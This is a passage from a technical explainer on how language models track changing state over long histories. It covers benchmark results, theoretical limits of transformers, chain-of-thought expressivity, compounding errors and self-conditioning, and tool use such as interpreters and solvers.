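In the standard coins task, one operation in ten is a swap. When Yen and colleagues raised this to nine in ten, the scores of the four models they compared fell by as much as half on shorter inputs. This drop fits the ranking of updates by difficulty, in which swaps are harder than running totals. By 128K tokens, scores on both versions had converged at around 60%, below the naive strategy's score.

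The other variation listed the order book's history with the newest order first. Most scores changed by less than three percentage points. Yen and colleagues infer that the models do not necessarily process the updates in sequence. That may be right, but a model that already fails to track the order book would also score the same in either direction.

Research on models' internals supports the idea that they look things up instead of updating a state. In *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Raman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 XL, an old and small model, a few sentences about objects moving between boxes and asked where one object was. The attention heads that mattered most focused on the box named in that object's last move. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) describes earlier work that similarly found that models gather the relevant facts when they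 reach the question instead of updating a state as they read. Looking facts up this way works for a timeout or an object in a box, but not for swaps.

### Thinking models that run out of room

In LEAPS, many models that reason in writing did worse than the base models they came from, even though they can record the state as they go. The table above shows this for Qwen 3.5 35B, whose thinking version was ahead at 8K tokens, behind at 16K, and far below the naive strategy at 128K.

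Yen and colleagues gave the open thinking models about 16,000 extra tokens for reasoning, but many used them all up stepping through every operation. One Qwen 3.5 trace on the cups task broke off at entry 817 without answering, after using about 20 tokens per entry. At this rate, following all 8,000 or so swaps in a 128K-token log would take about 160,000 tokens, ten times the allowance. Following only the swaps on the relevant table would take fewer than 2,000 tokens.

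Yen and colleagues varied the thinking allowance from 8K to 32K tokens on inputs of 64K and 128K. Scores sometimes rose between 8K and 16K but levelled off after that. The researchers conclude that more thinking is not enough to solve LEAPS, but for the cups task this goes further than the test can support. A model that writes out every swap would cover only about 1,600 of them with 32K tokens, so it would still stop long before the end of the log. The plateau shows that doubling an inadequate allowance doesn't help, and that the models did not switch to selecting the relevant swaps first, which would take far fewer tokens.

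### Ten updates in plain language

Length is less likely to cause problems in much shorter histories. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on up to ten updates in everyday language. In one task, one person holds an apple, another holds a banana and a third holds nothing, and they swap what they hold. In another, pressing a switch sets the lights in certain rooms to on or off.

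GPT-4o made almost no mistakes on either task. Without written reasoning, Llama 3 70B was always right after one swap of hands, but its accuracy fell to 58% after two swaps and 24% after ten, which is below chance. Telling it to reason in writing raised its accuracy after ten swaps to 62%. On the lights task, where each press overwrites the old setting, its accuracy after ten updates was 68% without written reasoning and 98% with it.

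GPT-4o was evidently writing out the steps even without instructions to reason, which makes its success less surprising. Rezaee and colleagues found that its answers grew longer as the number of updates increased, and that this trend was almost as strong as when they asked for reasoning.

In another version of the task, people standing in a line either swap places or move a given number of units to the left or right. Models did better with the numbered moves than with the swaps. In their written reasoning, they often added up all of one person's moves, as in 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, without following the order of events, a shortcut that does not work for swaps.

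Llama's failure after two swaps cannot come from a lack of depth, because the network has far more than two layers and swaps among three people are soluble in any case. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which tested an older version of ChatGPT, also suggests that the difficulty lies in updating. The model's accuracy fell with each change to a situation, but improved when the test skipped some steps and started from a more complicated state described in the prompt.

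### What the failures can be attributed to

On StateBench, frontier models' accuracy fell to chance on both soluble problems and general finite ones within the same range of lengths. If the theoretical limit explained these results, one would expect models to succeed on the soluble problems and fail on the general ones, because that is where the limit lies for an idealised transformer with logarithmic precision, assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. The results don't rule out limited expressivity (the range of problems a network could solve with ideal weights) as a cause, because nobody knows whether standard attention can solve every soluble problem.

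The limit also applies only to a single forward pass, and the frontier models are reasoning models, which can reason in writing before they answer. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* does not report how many tokens these models could use or whether they had tools. If they did reason in writing, a wrong answer may mean that they stopped early, took a shortcut or made a mistake in an intermediate step.

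The number of tokens is clearly part of the explanation in LEAPS. When a thinking model scores well below the naive strategy, it has usually failed to give an answer, and an unfinished trace is no evidence of what the network can or can't compute.

Small reading errors could also cause the collapse, even without a limit on depth. Suppose a model finds and applies each relevant line correctly 99.9% of the time. An aperiodic variable depends on only one line, so the model is almost always right. If the answer depends on 1,000 lines, the chance of getting them all right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and with 4,000 lines it is below 2%. These errors would affect soluble and general finite problems about equally, as in StateBench, because a mistake in a running total lasts as long as a mistake in a swap.

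Training also matters. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li and colleagues trained language models specifically to compose rearrangements, and the models consistently learned one of two working methods. One closely resembles combining neighbouring updates in pairs, which needs few layers. The 7-billion-parameter models that scored no better than chance on even the shortest general finite problems probably had enough layers to do this for a few dozen updates, but had never learned how.

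Separating these causes would require an experiment that changes one factor at a time and keeps the model and updates the same. To test the effect of the token budget, the experiment would raise it until every trace finishes. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) did something close to this with a counting task. It quadrupled the cap for 16 reasoning models that had run out of tokens at 8,192. Six then failed with wrong answers, eight ran out of tokens again, and two reached the end of the test, differences that the original cap had hidden.

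To test retrieval, the experiment would remove all the irrelevant lines. In the cups task, this means showing only the swaps on the table being asked about, which leaves the computation unchanged. A milder version would put the question before the log. *Trace as State* (2026) argues that a condition can be much easier to use when it comes before the information it applies to. In the server puzzle, a reader who knew the question from the start could follow one service instead of the whole arrangement.

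The test of expressivity has to come last, after training on both kinds of problem and with written reasoning switched off. The best pair for it is A5 and the soluble group of the same size from *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. If a trained model could follow the soluble group over far longer sequences than A5, the theoretical barrier would be the likely reason. The small transformers in that earlier experiment showed no such gap. Neither StateBench nor LEAPS makes this comparison, so their results show that current models lose track of long histories, but not that the barrier is the cause.

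## Writing out intermediate states as text

A language model can avoid combining many updates in one forward pass by writing down the state after each update. In theory this removes the depth limit, because a transformer that writes enough text can solve any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. But a long history takes a lot of text, and the model can make a mistake on any line.

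### How writing lifts the depth limit

Each token a transformer writes re-enters the network at the lowest layer, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text. After 1,000 tokens, a result in an 80-layer transformer may have passed through 80,000 layers in sequence.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a constant number of layers can simulate a circuit of any depth by writing out intermediate values as text. For a circuit of T gates, the transformer writes T tokens, one for the output of each gate. Before each token, attention fetches the gate's two inputs, either from the circuit's input or from tokens already written, and the rest of the layer combines them. A gate deep in the circuit takes no more work than one near the input, because the values it combines are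 already in the text.

A circuit that goes through the server log entry by entry needs a fixed number of gates for each entry. A transformer can therefore solve the S5 word problem by writing a number of tokens proportional to the number of swaps. If TC0 and NC1 differ, it cannot solve the problem without writing out steps. The construction needs only a fixed number of bits for each number in the network, but allows a different network for each input length.

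In another experiment in the same paper, small transformers were trained to compose rearrangements of five items. Networks that wrote out the partial results succeeded even with few layers. Control networks were trained to output the same partial results at each input position but did not read them back. Their accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five numbers. Both groups had seen the partial results in training, so the advantage came from reading them back.

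Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove a similar result for Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a long tape. Each token their transformer writes records one step of the machine, including the symbol written and the direction moved, rather than the whole tape. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the moves so far, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and reads off what it wrote. The written record turns a hard tracking problem into one like the timeout, where only the latest write matters.

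This construction assumes idealised attention and a slightly more flexible form of normalisation than standard transformers use. It shows that a suitable network exists but does not show that training would find it.

How much a model gains from writing out intermediate states depends on how much it writes. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the main results. The table lists them for transformers with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision.

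| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Every finite-state problem, including the server puzzle, but nothing that needs much more than n² steps of ordinary computation |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A logarithmic number of tokens adds little computational power because there are so few different texts of that length. If a model reads a log of 1,024 entries and may write ten binary tokens, it can produce only 1,024 different texts. A constant-depth circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. This makes the circuit wider, but its depth stays constant, so the problem remains in TC0.

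### How much text is necessary

Writing out a number of tokens proportional to the length of the log is enough to solve the server puzzle. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that far fewer tokens are not enough in a simplified model of the transformer, where each attention head looks only at the token with the highest score. In this model, the transformer needs no written steps for finite-state problems in AC0, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve without threshold gates. For any other finite-state problem, the number of written steps has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the input.

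The timeout is in AC0, but toggles, cyclic counters and swaps are not. In this model, the need to write out intermediate states therefore begins at the soluble level, one level below the theoretical limit on a single pass with logarithmic precision. This result does not depend on any unproven conjecture.

The light switch from the discussion of TC0 shows how the proof works. Amiri and colleagues show that fixing some log entries can make each activation in the network, and therefore each written token, depend on only a few of the entries left open. If the text is much shorter than the log, fixing those few entries too determines every written token and the final answer, while most of the log is still open. But nobody can know whether the light is on while even one entry is open, since that entry might be a flip, so the text cannot be much shorter than the log.

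Amiri and colleagues tested how few intermediate states a model needs to write by training transformers on the same problem, with up to 500 entries, and leaving out some of the states. The models succeeded when they wrote at least about one in every three states, and failed when they wrote fewer. Replacing the states with a row of dots helped much less, even when the row was much longer than the input. In the simplified model, the number of dots needed to solve the problem grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. Extra forward passes are therefore not enough, and the model also has to write something informative in them.

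These bounds concern the worst case and one type of attention. Ordinary attention can average over many tokens, and a threshold circuit solves the light switch in constant depth, so other models of the transformer may need far less text. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether transformers can learn any such shortcut. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they can learn the one-pass solution to the light switch. Its bound on a trained transformer's error grows exponentially with input length when the transformer answers in one pass, but only linearly when it writes out the steps. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proves linear lower bounds for other problems in a different abstract model, and finds that leading reasoning models often use substantially more tokens than these bounds require.

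Trained models seem to need written intermediate states even on problems that, in theory, they could solve without them. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) tested open models of up to 14 billion parameters on swaps among four lettered boxes. With only four items, a constant-depth solution exists, at least in an idealised transformer. When the models had to answer directly, the best was right 58% of the time after two swaps. From four swaps on, direct answers from the 12 models that could do the task in writing averaged 4.1% accuracy, about the same as random guessing (4.2%). When Qwen3 14B wrote the arrangement after each swap, it was right 99.7% of the time after 24 swaps.

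### The cost of 1,000 updates

The table estimates how many tokens a model would have to write to follow a 1,000-entry log of the five servers, depending on how it records the state.

| What the model writes | Tokens each time | Times written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swap, then all five servers with their services | 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| The five services in order, without labels | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
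| The entry number and new server of the web service, only when it moves | 5 | 400 | 2,000 |
| A single token that stands for the whole arrangement | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The third row assumes that the servers in each swap are chosen at random. Each swap involves two of the five servers, so on average two in five entries move the web service. This record is short, but it can't be used to answer a question about the cache.

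The last row is close to the theoretical minimum. It would require 120 special tokens, one for each arrangement, and a model that had learned how each of the ten possible swaps changes each arrangement. A general-purpose model is more likely to need the long format. In Xin's pilot tests with five unlabelled boxes, small models got almost no steps right. Xin then reduced the number of boxes to four, labelled their positions and had the models restate each swap.

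The long format is practical for a single question. The log takes another 15,000 tokens or so, and the total of 45,000 fits easily in the 128K-token inputs that LEAPS uses. However, the model has to make 30,000 forward passes in sequence instead of the one needed for a direct answer, which takes five minutes at 100 tokens per second. An agent that repeated this before every action would spend most of its time on it, and may reach its token limit before finishing, as many thinking models did in LEAPS. It takes much less computation to write one new line after each update, or to hand the calculation to software, which *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) considers necessary when extended reasoning fails.

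### Execution traces as written states

Computer programs are a good test of written states because software can supply the correct state after every line. The Code World Model (CWM), a transformer that Copet and colleagues released in 2025, was trained partly on execution traces of Python programs. These traces alternate between a line of code and the values of all the variables at that point, with two dots standing for a value that hasn't changed. Given a new program, CWM predicts the output by writing a trace of the same kind.

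*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) tested CWM on the S5 problem written as code. Each program initialized five variables, then repeatedly reassigned all of them at once with lines such as `a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d`. The programs had 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 of these lines, and an answer counted as correct only if all five final values were right. CWM's accuracy fell as the programs got longer and collapsed beyond 64 lines, even though the model wrote out the full state after every line.

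Rahmani traced most of these failures to errors in copying the commands. At each step, CWM has to write the next line of the program and then apply it to the latest state. In one example, the state was a = 6, b = 8, c = 6, and the next line was `a, b, c = b, a, c`. CWM wrote `a, b, c = c, a, b` instead. It applied this wrong command correctly, giving 6, 6, 8, and every later state followed from the copying mistake.

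In a second test, Rahmani inserted the correct command at each step, so CWM only had to predict the states. It was then 90% accurate at 128 steps. If CWM built each state on its own previous one, its accuracy per update was about 99.92%, since 0.9992¹²⁸ is roughly 0.9. That would be strong evidence that a transformer can carry a written state through a long series of the hardest kind of update.

The model may not have built on its own states. Rahmani's blog post on the study, also called *Debugging Code World Models*, says the test also inserted the correct intermediate state after each command. If so, CWM never had to recover from its own mistakes, and the 90% would measure single updates more than a chain of 128. The individual errors still point to copying as the main problem, but the comparison would overstate how well the model can track state over a long program.

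### Finding the next command

Applying a command is a local task, because the model needs only the command and the state just before it. But to find the next command, it has to go back to the program and locate the line after the one it just executed. The lines look alike and have no numbers. The model might find its place by searching for the command it copied last, but this fails if that command occurs more than once.

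Repeated commands quickly become common as programs get longer. There are only 120 rearrangements of five items, so a program of 128 lines must contain at least one repeat. If the lines are random, a program of 8 lines has on average 0.2 pairs of identical commands, one of 32 lines has about 4, and one of 64 has about 17. These repeats may help explain why CWM did well on short programs and failed on long ones. Rahmani does not test this, but numbering the lines would be a simple way to do so.

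The difficulty depends on where the model writes the states. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) distinguishes two formats. In one, the model writes all the states after reading the whole input, so it has to keep track of its place in the input. In the other, it writes each state alongside the update that produced it, so the update it needs next is always the next one in the text.

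An agent can often use the second format, because its harness returns the result of each tool call before the model chooses the next one. If the agent notes the new arrangement of the servers after every swap, it never has to search a long log for the next entry. CWM's problem is more relevant to an agent that joins a job late, or has kept no record and must reconstruct the state from its history.

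### Long traces and unreadable states

A full state after every line makes the trace long. Each step in the S5 programs takes roughly 45 tokens, half of them for the command and half for the five values. At this rate, 128 steps come to less than 6,000 tokens, so length alone probably does not explain the collapse there. A thousand steps would take 45,000 tokens, far more than the limit of 8,000 that Rahmani's paper gives for its tests on ordinary code. (The blog post gives 32,000.)

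Ordinary programs easily reach such lengths because a short loop can run many times. Two nested loops that go through every substring of a 100-character text take 5,050 iterations, and a trace would need at least one line for each. On CruxEval's short functions, only 0.8% of CWM's traces ran past the limit. On HumanEval, another set of Python problems, 4.1% did, almost as many as the 4.5% that ended in a wrong answer.

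Writing down a state also helps only if the model can work with what it has written. CWM answered 85.0% of the CruxEval problems correctly, and 73% of its wrong answers were text, although text made up only 46% of the expected outputs. Rahmani attributes this to tokenization, because the same characters can form different tokens depending on the characters around them. For example, the separator "-." is one token on its own, but that token does not appear when "a-.-.b" is tokenized, so a model asked to split the text at the separator has no matching token to find.

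To separate this problem from program length, Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another. On non-text data such as numbers and lists, CWM made no mistakes with five nested functions. On text, it was right 75% of the time with two functions and 25% with five. CWM averaged 95.3% accuracy on the individual text functions, so if errors were independent, it should have been right about 79% of the time with five, much more often than the 25% observed.

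### From step accuracy to horizon length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive a simple formula for how far a model should get if errors are independent. Suppose it carries out each step correctly with probability p, p stays the same throughout, and the model never corrects a mistake. The chance of no mistake in t steps is then pᵗ. The horizon length H is the number of steps at which this chance has fallen to a chosen level s:

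pᴴ = s

H × ln(p) = ln(s)

Hₛ = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of success, ln(s) is −0.693. If p is 0.99, ln(p) is −0.01005 and the horizon is 69 steps. If p is 0.999, the horizon is 693 steps. For small error rates, the horizon is approximately 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes gets about ten times as far. On a test of single steps, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 would raise the score by 0.9 percentage points.

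Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon considerably. With p = 0.999, the model can complete only ten steps if it must have a 99% chance of getting them all right. To have a 90% chance of following all 1,000 entries of the server log correctly, it must average no more than about one mistake in 9,500 steps.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, used this reasoning in a March 2023 debate to argue that language models have a fundamental flaw. One of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". A model that generates text token by token has some chance of going wrong at each token. If those chances are independent and the model can't recover, the probability of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with the answer's length.

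### A running sum and injected errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to test whether accuracy per step stays constant. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn it gets one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The task requires no planning and no knowledge beyond the prompt, so errors can come only from carrying out the steps.

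In the first experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families received one word per turn and had to give the new total without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3 32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

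The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation got longer. Two possible causes are the longer context and the growing number of a model's own wrong answers in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured how often the model updated correctly at turn 100.

Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start because of the length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context already contains its own mistakes. They suggest it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, because a series of wrong answers is most likely to continue with another.

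Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but they were no better at handling errors in their history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but their accuracy still fell when it contained mistakes.

Xin studied how models carry a mistake forward by replacing one arrangement in a model's own text with another valid one. The 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 continued correctly from the wrong arrangement in 97% to 100% of cases, and no model returned to the true one more than 6% of the time. In that experiment, a single mistake made the final answer wrong even though the later updates were right. Self-conditioning is a different problem because mistakes also make further mistakes more likely, so the error rate rises during the task.

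Something similar may happen to agents. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures from three agent benchmarks for cases in which an agent kept repeating or building on its earlier mistakes. They estimate that such cases make up about 20% of the failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. They caution that whether an agent's step is correct is often a matter of judgement. Unlike the experiments with injected errors, the annotations also can't show how the agent would have acted with a clean history.

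### Thinking models

Self-conditioning disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every previous answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may have weakened the models' tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. They suggest it may also have mattered that the context left out the models' earlier reasoning, and that their new reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers.

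Attempts to get the same effect without such training had mixed results. Ordinary written reasoning did not remove self-conditioning. Asking the Gemma models to check their previous total before continuing helped initially, but the checks filled the context and accuracy later fell more sharply. Qwen3's thinking models gained almost nothing from checking and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks. Removing all but the most recent turns from the context worked better. This is safe in a running sum, where the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, but an agent may need a fact from much earlier.

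Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a long list of words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. The results for four leading thinking models follow.

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
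| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5's result would mean one mistake in about 9,750 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's would mean one in about 1,900. The scores date from September 2025, a year before the release of the models in StateBench's frontier test, so they are better evidence of what written reasoning makes possible than of how today's models rank.

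The task is also easier than the server puzzle, because a running sum belongs to the soluble level and the numbers can be added in any order. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that such sums are in TC0, so a future model might learn to do long ones without written steps. GPT-5's 2,176 additions therefore don't show that it could follow 2,176 swaps. Lee's finding that a few leading models tracked 1,000 room swaps without error is more direct evidence that models can follow long sequences of swaps.

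As a harder alternative, Sinha and colleagues had models multiply a series of 2 × 2 matrices (tables of numbers), where the order matters. Without written reasoning, the models could not multiply even two matrices, and thinking again brought large gains. This task isn't a clean substitute for swaps either, because the model has to do increasingly long arithmetic as well as keep track of the state. Multiplying two matrices takes eight multiplications and four additions, and the numbers can grow by more than a digit with each further matrix, whereas the arrangement of five servers stays the same length.

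### Are compounding errors inevitable?

LeCun's conclusion assumes that accuracy per step is constant and that errors are independent. These assumptions often fail, though not always to the model's advantage. In the running-sum experiment, accuracy per step varied and earlier mistakes raised the rate of later ones, so the formula was too optimistic for models without thinking. It was also too optimistic for CWM's nested text functions. In Qwen3's thinking models, earlier mistakes did not make later ones more likely.

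The argument gives no estimate of how soon a model will fail, even where its assumptions hold. For any per-step accuracy below 100%, the chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, but at one mistake in 10,000 steps it takes almost 7,000 steps to fall to one half. Halving the error rate doubles that number. Forecasts of agents' capability also depend on whether agents fail at a constant rate over the course of a task.

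The assumption that a model never corrects itself makes the largest difference. Suppose it makes a mistake at 1% of steps, but has a 10% chance of correcting it at each later step. The chance that its state is correct then levels off at 10/11, or about 91%, as the task gets longer. Without corrections, the chance would be less than one in 20,000 after 1,000 steps, ignoring mistakes that happen to cancel out. An agent can usually tolerate past mistakes if its information is correct when it acts on it.

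A mistake in an overwritten value, such as the timeout, lasts only until the next write. Later swaps never correct a wrong arrangement, though, and Xin's results suggest that models without thinking almost never go back to correct one either. LeCun's assumption is therefore nearly true for the server puzzle, as long as the model works only from its latest written line.

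## Tools and fresh observation of the environment

A model that writes out intermediate states still has to apply every update itself. An agent with tools can avoid this by using a code interpreter to combine the updates. It can also query the environment for the current state, for instance by listing files, running tests or reading a database.

### Computing the state and looking it up

For the log of server swaps, the interpreter needs only a few lines of code:

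```
servers = ["web", "database", "cache", "queue", "search"]
for a, b in swaps:
    servers[a-1], servers[b-1] = servers[b-1], servers[a-1]
```

If `swaps` holds the four entries (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 5) and (1, 4), the result is queue, cache, search, database, web, as in the original example. The same loop works for a million entries. The serial computation happens outside the network, so the limit on a single forward pass does not apply.

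If the log is a file, the model can write a program that reads it, and the program stays the same length however long the log gets. If the log exists only in the agent's context, the model has to copy every swap into the program, which takes about 5,000 tokens for 1,000 swaps at five tokens each. The Code World Model also made most of its mistakes on long programs when copying commands.

The agent can run a command that lists what each server is running and see that the web service is on server 5, without using the log. This works however many swaps there were, even if the agent overlooked some. On the four-level scale of state tracking, the arrangement now behaves like an overwritten value, because each listing replaces the one before. *Aegis* (2025), which studies failures between agents and their environments, proposes building this into the tools. Whenever a call changes the agent's state,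 such as its current location, the tool's response includes the new state, so the agent doesn't have to work it out.

The interpreter works out the arrangement of servers from the log, so its answer is wrong if somebody swapped two servers without logging it. A query would show the actual arrangement, but only the current one. To find out where the cache was running earlier in the day, or how the servers would be arranged after ten planned swaps, the agent needs a list of updates and a way to combine them.

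### What the model still has to do

With either method, the model has to choose a suitable tool, give it the right updates or query, read the result correctly and detect when that result is out of date. The model can fail at any of these tasks, even though none requires a long chain of updates.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes how coding agents can misread a test result. The agents' instruction file contained an outdated test command. In 19 of 40 runs with Anthropic's Sonnet model, the agent's first check of its repair ran no tests at all. The test program exited with an error, but the agents had piped its output through a command that shortens text, so the shell reported that second command's success instead. The harm was small in this case because the outdated instructions did not affect whether the agents fixed the bug. In a longer job, an agent that trusted such a check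 would base later steps on a state it had never observed.

### The Deterministic Horizon

*The Deterministic Horizon*, which Dongxin Guo, Jikun Wu and Siu Ming Yiu presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures how much a tool can help models track exact states. They gave twelve models puzzles that involve rearranging 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. The models had to write the new order after each swap, and any series of swaps that reached the target counted as correct. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. In another condition, the models could call a solver, a program that finds the shortest solution and returns every step of it.

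Unaided accuracy fell to 50% at a depth of 19 to 31 swaps, depending on the model. Guo and colleagues call this depth the deterministic horizon. On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, the models solved 17–42% unaided and 76–94% with the solver. The table shows how the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, changed with depth.

| Depth of the puzzle | Unaided | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 swaps | 87.5% | 94.2% |
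| 11–20 | 64.5% | 93.8% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 92.1% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 89.4% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 86.7% |
| More than 50 | 6.6% | 82.3% |

The solver is exact at every depth, so the decline in the last column must come from how the model uses it. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to formatting, parsing and transcription, and a longer solution gives the model more to transcribe. GPT-4o also wrote less with the solver, about 310 tokens per puzzle compared with 1,850 without it.

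To explain the unaided results, the paper assumes that the chance of a mistake grows with each step:

e(d) = e₀ + g · d/L

Here e(d) is the error rate at step d, e₀ is the rate at the start, g is the speed at which attention weakens, and L is the number of steps over which attention keeps a usable view of the state. Adding up the error rates gives an upper bound on the chance of making no mistake in d steps, which is approximately

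exp(−e₀d − gd²/2L)

For GPT-4o, the paper uses e₀ = 0.02, g = 0.15 and L = 150. The error rate then rises from about 2% at the start to 4% at step 20. The bound reaches 50% when the two terms in the exponent add up to ln 2, or 0.693:

0.02d + 0.0005d² = 0.693

d² + 40d − 1,386 = 0

d = −20 + √1,786 ≈ 22.3

If the error rate stayed at 2%, the 50% point would be at 0.693/0.02, or 34.7 steps, so the growth in errors moves it about 12 steps earlier. The same formula gives 2.4 steps for a 95% chance of success.

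### The case for an architectural ceiling

Guo and colleagues interpret the horizon as a limit of the transformer architecture. They put this most strongly in their conference slides for *The Deterministic Horizon*, where they write that prompting and fine-tuning cannot raise the limit. Asking models to reason for longer raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) raised it by 0.9 points on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps. The paper had predicted a gain of less than 3 points if the limit was architectural.

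However, the paper's bound on capacity is far too high to explain the failures. With the sizes it assumes for GPT-4o, a single attention layer could read up to 18,425 bits about the state. Specifying the order of 16 items takes log₂ 16!, or 44.3 bits, about a four-hundredth of that. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that attention spreads over more positions as the text grows, which makes the state harder to read at each step. In open models, they found that attention was more spread out where accuracy was lower, but both change with depth, which could explain the correlation. They estimate that the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that the formula requires. The rest would have to come from a loss of attention to the relevant tokens, which they did not measure separately.

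The formula's fit does not establish the cause either. Only the ratio g/L affects the curve, so g = 0.30 and L = 300 would fit equally well, and the 150 steps are an assumption. Anything that makes mistakes more common on deeper puzzles could produce a similar curve. The number of items might do this, since 8 items never need more than 28 swaps, so all deeper puzzles have 12 or 16 items. As a control, Guo and colleagues cite a task in which models simulate a simple machine with the same number of states at every sequence length. GPT-4o's horizon was 21 steps there too, so the number of items is probably not the main reason.

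The puzzles also mix search with state tracking, since the model has to choose the swaps as well as follow them. In a sample of failed attempts from all the paper's tasks, 21% stopped before reaching the target and 11% got stuck in loops, which may be failures of planning. The solver does both the search and the tracking, so we can't infer from its large advantage how much an interpreter would help an agent that already has the list of updates.

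The fine-tuning evidence comes from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 5,000 solved puzzles. On puzzles of up to ten swaps, training raised its accuracy from 86.5% to 92.7%, eliminating almost half of its failures. The gain shrank as the number of swaps grew. A ceiling on state tracking would produce this pattern, but so might too little training for a small model to become reliable over long sequences.

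The choice of models is another weakness. The fitted curve comes from GPT-4o, and most of the other models date from mid-2025 or earlier. The reasoning models ran at medium effort, so Guo and colleagues treat their horizons as lower bounds. OpenAI's o3-mini had a horizon of 31, compared with 29 for the larger o3. The researchers suggest that o3-mini's way of reasoning extends its horizon beyond what the architecture would predict. If so, the horizon is not a fixed property of the architecture.

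Some of the horizons also fit poorly with the scores. Llama 3.3 70B has a horizon of 28 and GPT-4o has a horizon of 22, but Llama solved fewer of the puzzles deeper than 20 swaps (24.6% versus 28.3%). For both results to hold, Llama's accuracy would have to collapse almost immediately after its horizon.

Reasoning models have also gone much further on tasks that don't involve search. GPT-5 kept a running sum for more than 2,100 steps, and a few leading models followed 1,000 room swaps in Lee's tests. According to the slides, tool-free reasoning that matched the solver's scores beyond the horizon would change the conclusion. These runs don't quite meet that condition, because the tasks were different, but they rule out a general ceiling on exact state tracking at around 30 steps. The practical case for tools doesn't depend on such a ceiling, since GPT-4o did better with the solver at every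 depth.

### State that no query returns

A query can return only what some system has recorded or can measure, so it cannot show what a user currently believes or what another agent intends to do next. The agent can ask the user or the other agent, but the answer may be incomplete, and a user who has to confirm every assumption gains little from having an agent.

If the agent doesn't ask, it has to infer this kind of state from the history. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that the usual loop of observing and acting works well when the current observation is enough to choose the next action. When it isn't, the agent needs a belief state, and the paper questions whether reasoning over the raw text of the history can reliably supply one.

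A user might say on Monday that the web service must stay on server 5, then mention on Wednesday that server 5 will be switched off on Friday. The user never withdraws the first instruction, but it cannot be followed after Friday. *STALE* (2026) tests how models handle such conflicts between stored beliefs and newer evidence, using 400 scenarios on everyday topics with histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Its questions test whether a model recognises that the old belief is outdated, rejects a question that presupposes it, and acts on the new state without a reminder. The best model got 55.2% right. Models often retrieved the new evidence but failed to act on it, so better search alone would not be enough.

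There seem to be no comparable measurements of how well agents track each other's intentions. Tracking intentions is at least as hard in principle, because another agent can change its plan without leaving a trace in the shared environment.

### Changes since the last look

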